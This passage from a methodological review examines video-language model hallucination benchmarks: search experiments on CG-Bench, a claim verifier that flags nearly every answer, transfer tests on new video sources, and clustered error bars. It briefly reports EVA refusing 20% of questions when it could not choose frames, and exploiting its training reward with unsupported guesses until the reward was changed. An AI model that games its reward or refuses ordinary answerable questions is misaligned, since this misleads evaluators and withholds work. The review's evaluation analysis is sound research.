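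In *EVA*, the model's developers (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) report very different results, an accuracy of 26.2% and an SAH ratio of 5.0%. They report 18.1% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they trained EVA from, which is fairly close to the 14.2% that Gong and colleagues found. The two papers differ by about 4 points on the base model but 26 points on EVA. Several people worked on both EVA and ELV-Halluc, so the higher score isn't independent, but they presumably knew how to run EVA on the benchmark.

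The low score probably reflects the set-up more than EVA's ability. EVA is a single model, not the multi-agent framework Gong and colleagues describe. It starts with only the question, requests frames from chosen parts of the video, and writes out its reasoning before answering. A scorer designed for a bare "Yes" or "No" might reject such output. Or the prompt might have made EVA answer "yes" to nearly everything. The raw answers would show which happened. Even the 26.2% reported by EVA's developers, the highest score in their comparison, is about what random yes-or-no guessing would get.

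Video-R1 shows a similar problem on VideoHallucer. On questions about objects and their relations, it gets 72.0% of basic questions and 68.5% of hallucinated questions right with 16 frames, but only 4.5% and 5.0% with 64 frames. If it had answered every question "yes" or "no", it would have been wrong about 95% of the time on both kinds, and a constant bias toward one answer couldn't produce that result. Most of its outputs were probably errors or text that the scorer couldn't parse. Gong and colleagues describe the fall in its overall score, from 42.6% to 29.2%, as a loss of performance with more frames, but much of the fall may be unrelated to hallucination.

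### Giving the system the right moment

Benchmarks differ in their videos, questions and scoring. To isolate the effect of search, Gong and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the part of the video a system could see. They used 2,522 questions about 227 CG-Bench videos, including 444 questions from the benchmark's hallucination category. The median video lasts 26 minutes, and the median segment containing the evidence lasts 10 seconds.

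They tested EVA, VideoMind and Video-R1. EVA could request frames only from the assigned window. VideoMind's answering module received the assigned window instead of the one its search module chose. Video-R1, which doesn't search, received frames from the window. These tests and the experiments on damaged frames and wider windows took 60,008 runs in total.

The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals. The random and wrong windows are as long as the correct one, and the wrong window comes from the longest part of the video that contains no evidence.

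| What the system could see | Video-R1 | VideoMind | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct window | 47.2% (44.9–49.6) | 49.3% (47.0–51.6) | 46.6% (44.2–48.9) |
| Window from its own search | – | 35.9% (33.6–38.2) | 34.1% (31.8–36.4) |
| Whole video | 33.3% (31.1–35.4) | 34.8% (32.5–37.1) | 27.0% (25.1–28.9) |
| Random window | 30.6% (28.7–32.6) | 31.4% (29.3–33.4) | 29.0% (27.0–31.1) |
| Wrong window | 30.7% (28.6–32.8) | 30.6% (28.4–33.0) | 27.2% (25.3–29.1) |

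Using the correct window instead of a random one raised accuracy by 17.6 points for EVA (interval 14.9 to 20.2), 17.9 for VideoMind (15.8 to 20.0) and 16.6 for Video-R1 (14.5 to 18.8). Each comparison uses the same questions and the same system, so this is strong evidence that answers depend on seeing the right moment.

The agents' own searches captured only about a quarter of that gain. Compared with a random window, they raised accuracy by 5.0 points for EVA (2.7 to 7.3) and 4.5 for VideoMind (2.6 to 6.4). A random ten-second window in a 26-minute video rarely includes the evidence, so its accuracy is close to a blind score. The agents would therefore get most of their correct answers even if they searched the wrong part of the video.

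Searching the video raised VideoMind's score by only about one point compared with showing it the whole video. EVA gained seven points from searching, but it normally chooses its own frames, and at first it refused to answer 20% of questions when it couldn't choose them. A follow-up prompt reduced the refusals to 4%. On a set of shorter videos, searching didn't improve either agent's score, so its benefit seems to depend on how much irrelevant footage there is.

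#### How much of the error comes from search

EVA answers 65.9% of questions wrongly with its own search and 53.4% wrongly when given the correct window. A perfect search would therefore remove about a fifth of its errors, and the same is true of VideoMind. The experiment doesn't show what causes the rest. Gong and colleagues call the search stage "the dominant source of downstream error", which goes further than these results support.

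The claim relies on comparing the effect of moving the window with the effect of damaging frames inside the correct one. Dropping or replacing half of those frames changed accuracy by about 5 points at most, roughly a quarter of the effect of moving the window. But moving the window usually removes all the evidence, while damaging half the frames leaves the rest intact. Sampling 32 frames from ten seconds gives about three a second, so even half of them may show the event clearly. Replacing all the frames with footage from elsewhere would amount to giving the system a wrong window.

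#### Wrong frames and missing frames

The frame experiment also compares two kinds of bad evidence. Gong and colleagues either dropped some of the frames or replaced them with frames from at least a minute away in the same video, keeping the original timestamps. If the question is what a cook adds after the onions, the system may have to guess when frames are missing, but frames from a different dish give it a specific wrong answer.

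Dropping three-quarters of the frames lowered EVA's accuracy by 5.7 points (−0.3 to 11.6) and Video-R1's by 1.7 (−3.0 to 6.2). Replacing them lowered EVA's by 6.7 points (1.0 to 12.6) and Video-R1's by 4.3 (0.0 to 8.9). Gong and colleagues conclude that wrong evidence does substantially more harm than missing evidence.

Replacing frames plausibly lowers accuracy more than the other kind of damage does, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Across the three systems and three levels of damage, accuracy was lower with replaced frames in seven of nine comparisons, and by about 2 points on average over all nine. For EVA at the highest level, the two kinds of damage differ by one point. Gong and colleagues would need to report an interval for the direct comparison, because the fact that one interval includes zero and the other doesn't isn't evidence of a difference between them.

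#### Why a precise window matters less

A common measure of search quality divides the overlap between the chosen and correct windows by the total time they cover. If the evidence lasts 10 seconds and an agent selects 80 seconds around it, the score is 12.5%. Yet when Gong and colleagues widened the correct window eightfold on 300 questions, accuracy was only 2 to 4 points lower than when they doubled it, well within the margin of error. At sixteen times the original width, accuracy fell below 40% for EVA and Video-R1 but stayed at 45.3% for VideoMind.

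They therefore recommend measuring whether the chosen window contains the evidence, allowing for a reasonable amount of extra footage. An agent that improves its overlap score by trimming a window that already contains the evidence may not become any more accurate.

#### What these accuracies leave open

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer to a CG-Bench question isn't necessarily a hallucination. An unreadable answer counts as an error even if it makes no false claim, although such answers were rare. A system can also choose the right answer but invent the reason for it. The experiment shows how search affects correctness, so any conclusion about hallucination needs a separate measure.

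The experiment also tests only one trained version of each design. Video-R1 lost more accuracy than the other two when half its frames were replaced, but this could be due to its training data rather than its lack of a search stage. Zhang and colleagues took some of EVA's training questions from CG-Bench and don't say which, so the experiment may include some of them. This overlap could inflate EVA's accuracy and help explain why it came first on CG-Bench in the comparison of five systems. It is unlikely to explain the benefit of the correct window, which was about the same for all three.

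### Do benchmark scores predict this dependence?

Gong and colleagues also tested whether a system's benchmark scores predict how much it gains from the correct window. They ran each of the three systems with 16, 32 and 64 frames, which gave nine configurations, and compared the gains with scores on LVBench, ARGUS and VideoHallucer. None of the scores had a detectable relationship with the gain.

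Nine configurations are too few to rule out a relationship. For VideoHallucer's paired accuracy, the correlation was −0.17, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.60, so the relationship could be strong in either direction. The gains also varied too little to be predicted. They ranged from 11.5 to 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, while the standard error of each gain was between 2 and 3. Most of the variation could therefore be noise, which a benchmark can't predict.

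The ARGUS score in this test is ROUGE-L, not the hallucination cost. ROUGE-L measures how much of a caption's wording matches the reference, so the result doesn't show whether the hallucination cost would have predicted the gain.

A larger analysis compared individual questions, with 2,522 per agent, so it provides better evidence than the nine configurations. EVA and VideoMind were more likely to answer correctly when more of their frames came from the correct window, but this overlap didn't predict which questions they would improve on when given that window. The result still doesn't count against VideoHallucer or ARGUS as measures of hallucination, because they weren't designed to identify which stage of an agent had failed.

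### Correct answers without support

Gong and colleagues measured hallucination separately from correctness using DR.V, a tool that checks the claims in an answer against frames from the video. They withhold its reference for anonymous review, but its name, test set and categories match the system that Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dr.V*. That system uses a language model to call tools that locate the relevant objects and events, then checks whether the answer fits the results. It sorts errors into three levels: what is visible, how it changes over time, and what a viewer can infer from it.

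Luo and colleagues also built a test set, Dr.V-Bench, with 10,000 questions about 4,974 videos from 15 existing datasets. Gong and colleagues ran DR.V on 900 answers to questions about the test set's longer videos. Depending on the agent, between 42% and 65% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support in the video.

Some of these answers may be guesses from general knowledge, which blind tests detect, but correct answers can also involve other errors. Suppose an agent correctly answers that a mechanic picks up a wrench. It may have looked at the wrong part of the video and happened to see another wrench. Or it may have seen the right moment but added that the wrench came from a red toolbox that doesn't exist. Ordinary accuracy counts all of these answers as fully correct.

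Training can encourage guessing, since rewarding correct answers also rewards lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues noticed that EVA could earn rewards during training with plausible guesses that the frames didn't support. They changed the reward for multiple-choice questions so that EVA earned the full amount only if a second model, given the last frames EVA had retrieved, also answered correctly. They also added open-ended questions, which are harder to guess. Gong and colleagues don't say in their text where EVA falls in the range from 42% to 65%, so it isn't clear how well these changes worked.

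The range depends on DR.V's accuracy. DR.V examines a limited number of frames and may miss evidence that appears between them. If 80 of 100 correct answers had real support and DR.V missed it for 30% of those 80, it would report 44 unsupported answers instead of 20. Gong and colleagues don't report a human check of these verdicts, and DR.V returned no verdict in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases. The finding is good evidence that correct answers can lack support, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

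### A hallucination rate stuck near 100%

On Dr.V-Bench, the agents' hallucination rates, as measured by DR.V, differed by more than 20 percentage points, although their accuracies were much closer. Gong and colleagues then ran DR.V on 4,884 answers to CG-Bench questions. It reported a hallucination in nearly 100% of them, regardless of which agent wrote the answer or which window the agent was given. Replacing a random window with the correct one raised accuracy by about 17 points but hardly changed the hallucination rate.

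Gong and colleagues suggest that two features of the new setting caused this. The agents' long answers to CG-Bench questions contained many claims to check, and DR.V had only a few frames from each long video to check them against. Both make it more likely that DR.V will find at least one claim it can't confirm.

The effect of answer length follows from simple probability. If DR.V rejects each claim with probability p, independently of the others, it reports a hallucination in an answer with k claims with probability

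1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows what happens to the reported rate if a real improvement lowers p from 30% to 20%.

| Claims per answer | Reported rate before | Reported rate after | Visible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| 15 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 3 points |

The improvement per claim is the same for short and long answers, but it barely changes the metric when answers are long. A score based on the share of rejected claims wouldn't have this problem.

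Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Gong and colleagues also tried a graded version of the verdict, and its score stayed between 0.746 and 0.768 for every agent and window. Those scores are well below the maximum, so a ceiling doesn't explain why they varied so little.

Sparse frames could account for both results. If DR.V took 32 frames from a 26-minute video, for example, they would be about 49 seconds apart, and only about a fifth of ten-second events would appear in any of them. DR.V then could not confirm most true statements about those events. Giving the agent the correct window would improve its answer without giving DR.V any more evidence to check it with.

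It is also possible that DR.V's verdicts were right and nearly all the answers did contain a hallucination. These are fairly small models writing long answers, and their hallucination costs on ARGUS were above 50%. The verdicts would still be useless for comparing agents, because nearly every answer would get the same one. Having people check a sample of the answers against the full videos would show whether the verdicts are right.

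The same question applies to EVA's score on ELV-Halluc. Gong and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may not suit agents that request frames, just as DR.V doesn't seem to suit long answers about long videos. But they didn't run ELV-Halluc with correct and random windows, so this is a guess. The 26.2% that EVA's developers reported is better evidence that something went wrong in the test.

### Checking a metric on new videos

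Gong and colleagues recommend testing a hallucination metric before using it on a new kind of video, by making a change that is known to affect the model's behaviour. A convenient test is to run the same system on the same questions, once with the correct window and once with a random one, and confirm that accuracy changes. If both sets of answers get nearly the same score on the metric, researchers shouldn't use it to compare systems on those videos.

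The check needs only a small number of videos with marked evidence. If the correct window raises accuracy by 17 points and 40% of answers change between right and wrong, 200 independent questions give a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the gain would be about four standard errors. CG-Bench already marks the evidence, but for other videos someone would have to find and mark it for each question.

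Failing the check is more informative than passing it. A metric might pass because agents write shorter answers, with fewer claims to reject, when they see the correct window. Comparing answers of similar length would test for this. Researchers should also have people label some answers from the new videos as supported or unsupported and compare their labels with the metric's results, because a change in accuracy shows only that the answers differ in correctness.

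## Testing whether a gain carries over to new videos

A mitigation method that raises a benchmark score may work only on that benchmark's clips and questions. Developers can check this by testing the method on videos from a source they didn't use to develop it. However, a second benchmark doesn't always provide such videos, and the new videos may be harder or easier than the old ones.

### Different benchmarks with the same source

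Papers often report results on a second benchmark as evidence that a gain is general. But benchmarks with different questions can take their videos from the same source. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists ActivityNet as a source for six of the 19 video hallucination benchmarks: VidHalluc, VideoHallucer, HAVEN, FactVC, EventHallusion and NOAH. It is the only source listed for EventHallusion and NOAH.

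Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their method on EventHallusion and VideoHallucer, which both use ActivityNet. Training data can overlap with the benchmarks too. Pu and colleagues trained their Factual-Aware Evaluator on ActivityNet segments and tested it on VideoHallucer, HAVEN and VidHalluc, all of which list ActivityNet. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the gain carries over to new footage.

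Two benchmarks that draw on the same source may not share any videos, and the survey doesn't report how many clips in each came from ActivityNet. Questions can also matter more than footage. Three older contrastive methods raised EventHallusion scores but lowered VideoHallucer scores, even though the benchmarks share a source. A different result on a second benchmark therefore can't be attributed to its videos unless the questions and scoring stay the same.

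### Four levels of change

The table lists changes to the test set, ordered by how much the videos differ from those in the original benchmark.

| Change | Example | Likely explanation if the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on the old videos | Reworded questions, or a different share of "yes" answers | The method suits the old wording or answer balance |
| New videos from the same source | More ActivityNet clips, chosen by the same procedure | The method suits the particular test items |
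| A new source | Everyday activities that volunteers film themselves | The method depends on the old source's subjects, editing or camera work |
| A new kind of video | First-person, traffic or generated footage | The method doesn't suit that kind of video |

Only the last two changes test transfer, which means whether a gain persists on a video distribution that was not used to develop the method. The smaller changes still help locate a loss. If a gain has already disappeared on fresh clips from the same source, the new kind of video isn't needed to explain the loss.

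### Test sets from other sources

First-person footage differs from most benchmark videos because the camera moves with the wearer and hands often block the view. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) provides a hallucination benchmark for such footage. Some of its questions have a false premise, such as "Why did the person leave their hat?" when the video contains no hat. Others replace the object the person is handling with another one visible in the scene.

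For traffic, *RoadSocial* (Parikh, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) uses social-media videos from surveillance cameras, handheld cameras and drones. *MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise movements such as opening or closing a book. Its videos come from the public dataset Something-Something V2, volunteers' recordings and the internet.

| Test set | Videos | Questions | Format | Length |
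|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGOILLUSION | 1,400 | 8,000 | Yes/no and open-ended | 30 seconds to over 5 minutes |
| RoadSocial | 13,200 | 260,000 | Open-ended, graded by a GPT model | Up to about 5 minutes |
| MHBench | 1,200 | Three per video | A yes/no pair and a three-way choice | 2 to 36 seconds |

MHBench is the easiest of these to compare with VideoHallucer because it also reports paired accuracy, the yes-percentage difference and the false-positive ratio. The videos filmed by volunteers are the most useful for a transfer test because they can't have appeared in older training sets. Kong and colleagues don't give the number of videos from each source in the main text, so a researcher would have to identify the volunteers' videos in the released files, and there may be few of them.

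RoadSocial covers road events in general, so a hallucination test should use only its questions about events that didn't happen. Language models helped write its questions, so people should check a sample before relying on them.

EGOILLUSION may be too hard to show whether a gain carries over. The best model averaged 59.4%, compared with 86.1% for people. If many of the questions have only two possible answers, 59.4% isn't far above guessing, and a weak model may understand these videos too poorly for a mitigation method to help. Some questions also require sound, so they don't suit a model that receives only frames.

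### Checking for overlap

Whether a source is new depends on the method and the model. Ego4D supplied some of the videos in both ARGUS and EGOILLUSION, so first-person video isn't entirely new to a method developed on ARGUS. Seth and colleagues mark which of their open models trained on first-person footage. The five that did averaged 56.2%, compared with 57.6% for the four that didn't. Training on a kind of video therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, though the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that such training is useless.

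Overlap with the data used to train or tune the method is the most serious problem, because it can inflate the gain directly. Overlap with the underlying model's training data will often raise scores both with and without the method, which may leave less room for a gain.

When the training and test videos come from the same website, a researcher can begin by comparing video identifiers. To find re-uploads and edited copies, which this misses, software can run sampled frames through a visual encoder and search the training data for frames with nearly identical encodings. People should then look at the closest matches. Questions need a separate check for long runs of shared words, since a model may have trained on a benchmark's text without its videos.

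Few developers publish all their training data, so these checks are often impossible for the underlying model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses an indirect check, which measures the probability a model assigns to the text of the test questions. An unusually high probability suggests that the questions were in the training data. This check requires access to token probabilities and can't detect whether the test videos were in the training data. The safest alternative is to film new videos after the model's release and keep them private until the test is over.

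### Running the test

The procedure below compares a method's gain on the benchmark where developers tuned it, the home set, with its gain on new videos.

1. Choose the new videos, and write questions in the same format and with the same share of "yes" answers as the home set.
2. Fix every setting, including the prompt, the number of frames, the strength of the method and the rule for scoring answers.
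3. Write down the main measure and the largest loss of gain that would still count as carrying over.
4. Run the model with and without the method on both sets, along with the sham controls from the POPE case.
5. Confirm that the metric still responds on the new videos, for example by comparing answers from the right and wrong parts of a recording.
6. Calculate the gain on each set, the difference between the gains and its 95% interval.
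7. Publish the answer to every question, so that others can repeat the calculation.

If a developer adjusts a setting after seeing the results on the new videos, those videos become part of the development data, and the next test needs another set.

The results for MotionCD, the method that contrasts a video with its reverse, show why the settings should be chosen first. Kong and colleagues chose its settings by trying combinations on one model, VideoChat2-Mistral, and then applied them to others. On MHBench, paired accuracy rose by 16.9 points for that model and by 2.9 points for Video-LLaVA, but fell by 2.3 points for VideoChat2. The models may simply respond differently to the method, but the gain for VideoChat2-Mistral is a poor guide to the results for the other two.

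Other fields of evaluation have similar procedures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts one that includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must come from noise or a fault in the procedure. The original procedure also fixes equivalence bounds in advance, which serve the same purpose as the third step above. Without such bounds, a developer could run a small test, find no clear difference and claim that the gain had carried over.

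### A worked example

Suppose a method raises accuracy from 60% to 68% on the home set and from 50% to 52% on new videos. Each set has 1,000 questions, each about a different video, and the method changes 20% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| | Home set | New videos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the method | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the method | 68% | 52% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 140 | 110 |
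| Right answers spoiled | 60 | 90 |
| Gain | 8 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 5.3 to 10.7 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

With the method, the model scores 16 points lower on the new videos. It would still have scored 10 points lower without the method, because the new set is harder for it. The gain from the method is therefore 6 points smaller on the new videos.

The standard error of each gain, from the formula used earlier for ARP-CD, is about 1.4 points. Because the sets contain different videos, the standard error of the difference between the gains is:

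√(1.39² + 1.41²) = 1.98 points

The loss is 6 points, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) of about 2 to 10. The method almost certainly helps less on the new videos, and it may not help there at all, because the interval for the 2-point gain includes zero.

These figures depend on comparing the model's two answers to each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis because questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for another. If a researcher had only the four overall accuracies and treated them as independent, the interval for the loss would run from −0.1 to 12.1 and no longer exclude zero.

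Detecting a smaller loss takes many more questions. If the true loss were 3 points, each set would need about 3,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 in each, an observed loss of 3 points would have an interval from about −1 to 7, which is too wide to show either that the method had lost anything or that the gain had carried over.

#### Several questions per video

Questions about the same video aren't independent. If a method helps a model notice that a man is holding a hammer, it may correct the answers to several questions about him. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that allows for this. Each question again scores +1, −1 or 0, and g is the average:

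clustered SE = (1/n) × √[sum over videos of (sum of (score − g) over that video's questions)²]

When several questions about a video change in the same direction, their deviations add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger. In Miller's examples with text benchmarks, clustering made the standard error of a score between 1.1 and 3 times as large.

If every video has m questions and the scores within a video correlate at r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √[1 + (m − 1)r]. The table applies this to the worked example, but with 200 videos in each set and five questions per video.

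| Correlation within a video | Standard error multiplied by | 95% interval for the 6-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.1 to 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.8 to 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | −0.7 to 12.7 |
| 1 | 2.24 | −2.7 to 14.7 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the test can no longer rule out that the method works equally well on both sets. At a correlation of 1, the five questions about a video provide no more information than one.

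Correlation between results on questions about the same video matters more on some benchmarks than others. VideoHallucer has almost as many videos as question pairs, so treating the pairs as independent changes little. RoadSocial has about 20 questions per video. If the correlation were 0.2, then 1,000 questions about 50 of its videos would provide about as much information as 208 independent questions. Using one question about each of 1,000 videos would be better.

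Videos can form clusters too. VideoHallu has seven clips for each prompt, so a researcher should group its questions by prompt. If the two test sets use the same videos with different questions, the two gains are correlated, and the researcher has to treat each video as one cluster across both sets. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

When a model samples its answers at random, averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging reduced the error in a paired comparison on 164 coding problems from about 4% to between 1% and 2%. If a method involves training, researchers should also repeat the training.

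#### The share of the gain retained

In the worked example, the method kept an estimated 25% of its gain, but that figure is much less precise than it looks. Its 95% interval runs from about −10% to 66% when the questions are independent. The share is even less reliable when the home gain is small. For example, ViSSRes raised LLaVA-NeXT's score by 0.3 points on VideoHallucer and 9.5 points on VideoHallu, so its "share retained" would be about 3,000%.

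Tuning on the home set can also make the share of the gain that carries over look too low. If 3 of the 8 points came from choosing settings that happened to suit the home questions, a method that carried over perfectly would gain only 5 points on new videos. A third test set, with fresh videos from the home source, would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the change in video. The drop in the gain from the old home videos to the fresh ones would estimate the first, and the drop from the fresh home videos to the new source would estimate the second.

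Papers should therefore report both gains and the difference between them, each with an interval. The share of the home gain that carries over is useful only when the home gain is large compared with its standard error and comes from questions that nobody used for tuning, and when the starting accuracy is similar on both sets.

### When researchers rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Researchers in other fields have rebuilt heavily used benchmarks to see whether progress on them was real. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that had guided research on image classification for about a decade. They took 10,000 images for ImageNet from Flickr and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that the original set was drawn from, and followed the original labelling procedures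 as closely as they could.

Every model tested scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the rankings hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best came first. Later models also lost less than earlier ones. Each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If years of tuning had produced gains that applied only to the old images, later models should have lost the most.

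Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. For ImageNet, they asked at least ten people whether each image showed a given object. Accuracy on their first new test set was about 12 points lower than on the original, but when they built another set from the images that people chose most often, it was about 2 points higher than on the original. All the images had correct labels, so changing the selection rule alone raised accuracy by about 14 points.

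Even careful matching can fail. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that ten votes are a noisy measure of how readily people recognise an image. An image that only six in ten people would choose may get eight votes by luck. If the new pool contains more images like this than the old one, sets with the same average vote can still differ in difficulty. Matching new videos to old ones using a few people's ratings could fail in the same way.

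The CIFAR-10 results also show how difficulty distorts the share of a gain retained. One older model scored 93.0% on the original images and 84.9% on the new ones, while the best model scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The best model's lead grew from 5.4 points to 10.6, so the share retained was 196%. But its advantage in errors was about the same on both sets. It made 77% fewer errors than the older model on the original images and 70% fewer on the new ones.

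Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen:

accuracy = Φ[(skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty)]

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Adding 0.25 inside the brackets raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but only from 90% to 94%. The same improvement can therefore produce different gains in percentage points when one test set is harder than the other. For yes/no questions, also reporting the change in d′ reduces this problem, because d′ is already measured in the units used inside the brackets.

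### When researchers rewrote a mathematics test

Zhang and colleagues did something similar for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems for language models. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and checked that the two sets were about equally hard. Annotators solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones in 15 minutes. Other annotators, given four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

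This time, the drop in score differed between models. The largest drops were about 8%, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

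A model whose score dropped could still have learned to solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of them. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, however, did substantially worse on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of Goodhart's law.

The difference from ImageNet is probably due to training data. Image classifiers were trained on a fixed set of images separate from the test images, so the test could influence them mainly through researchers' choices. Language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions. Both risks apply to video-language models.

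### Does heavy reuse do much harm?

The ImageNet results suggest that researchers can reuse a benchmark for years without making it useless. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models often make the same errors, so testing a hundred of them gives fewer chances for a lucky result than testing a hundred unrelated ones.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides more direct evidence. For each model, it tried 30 random combinations of settings and chose the best one twice, once on separate validation data and once on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a smaller test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models' rankings barely changed when all of them were tuned the same way.

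Mitigation papers usually make a less equal comparison. The new method has settings to tune, while ordinary decoding may have none, and competing methods may use settings that someone else chose for another benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one tuned on validation data. In their MRPC results, RoBERTa scored 86.0% and DeBERTa 86.2% when both were tuned on validation data, but RoBERTa reached 87.1% when tuned on the test set. Tuning only RoBERTa on the test set would therefore have put it in first place.

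An increase of 1.0 to 1.6 points is also larger than ARP-CD's 0.70-point lead on VideoHallucer with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When Fregonara and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 settings on the new images collected by Recht and colleagues, the small advantage from tuning on the test set could no longer be distinguished from noise. Their experiment covers a single random search, so a long series of choices, each based on the previous result, could produce a larger effect.

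The number of possible answers may matter as well. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many possible answers reduces the overfitting caused by reusing a test set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while VideoHallucer has only "yes" and "no", so it may be less protected.

Another common explanation is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on a single overall score, which limits how much they learn about the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attacker who submitted thousands of random mixtures of two language models, then used the feedback to combine them. When the attacker saw only new record overall scores, the combined system ranked first on the reused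 questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw separate task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks.

Developers of video methods also see many scores, including separate results for categories and benchmarks. But few would submit thousands of variants, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. So heavy reuse probably leaves large differences between complete models mostly intact. A tuned method's lead of a point or two on about 1,000 yes/no pairs deserves much less trust.

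The studies that found gains carried over also used new test items of the same kind as the old ones. A gain that holds on new Flickr photographs or new ActivityNet clips could still disappear on traffic camera footage.

### Few tests of video methods on new sources

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that fixed the settings of a method for reducing video hallucination, then compared its gain on its original benchmark with its gain on videos from a source deliberately held out. Such studies may exist, but they don't seem to be common.

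Gao and colleagues came closest to testing whether a gain carries over to new videos. They compared settings for ViSSRes on VideoHallucer and also tested it on VideoHallu's generated clips. With ViSSRes, Video-LLaVA gained 10.7 points on VideoHallucer and 9.4 on VideoHallu.

The gain on VideoHallu is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 1.8 points if Gao and colleagues used all 3,233 questions, 20% of the answers changed, and changes within a prompt had a correlation of 0.2. The gain is encouraging evidence that ViSSRes helps with generated video. But the two benchmarks differ in question format as well as in their videos, and the gain on VideoHallucer may come from a better balance of "yes" and "no" answers.

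MotionCD's developers reported large gains on MHBench, but in the later comparison by Cai and colleagues, the method lowered the VideoHallucer scores of all four models. The change of videos may not be the cause, because Cai and colleagues also used different models and questions. Running MotionCD on both benchmarks with the same model and settings would remove the difference in models, and writing MHBench-style questions for VideoHallucer's clips would remove the difference in questions.
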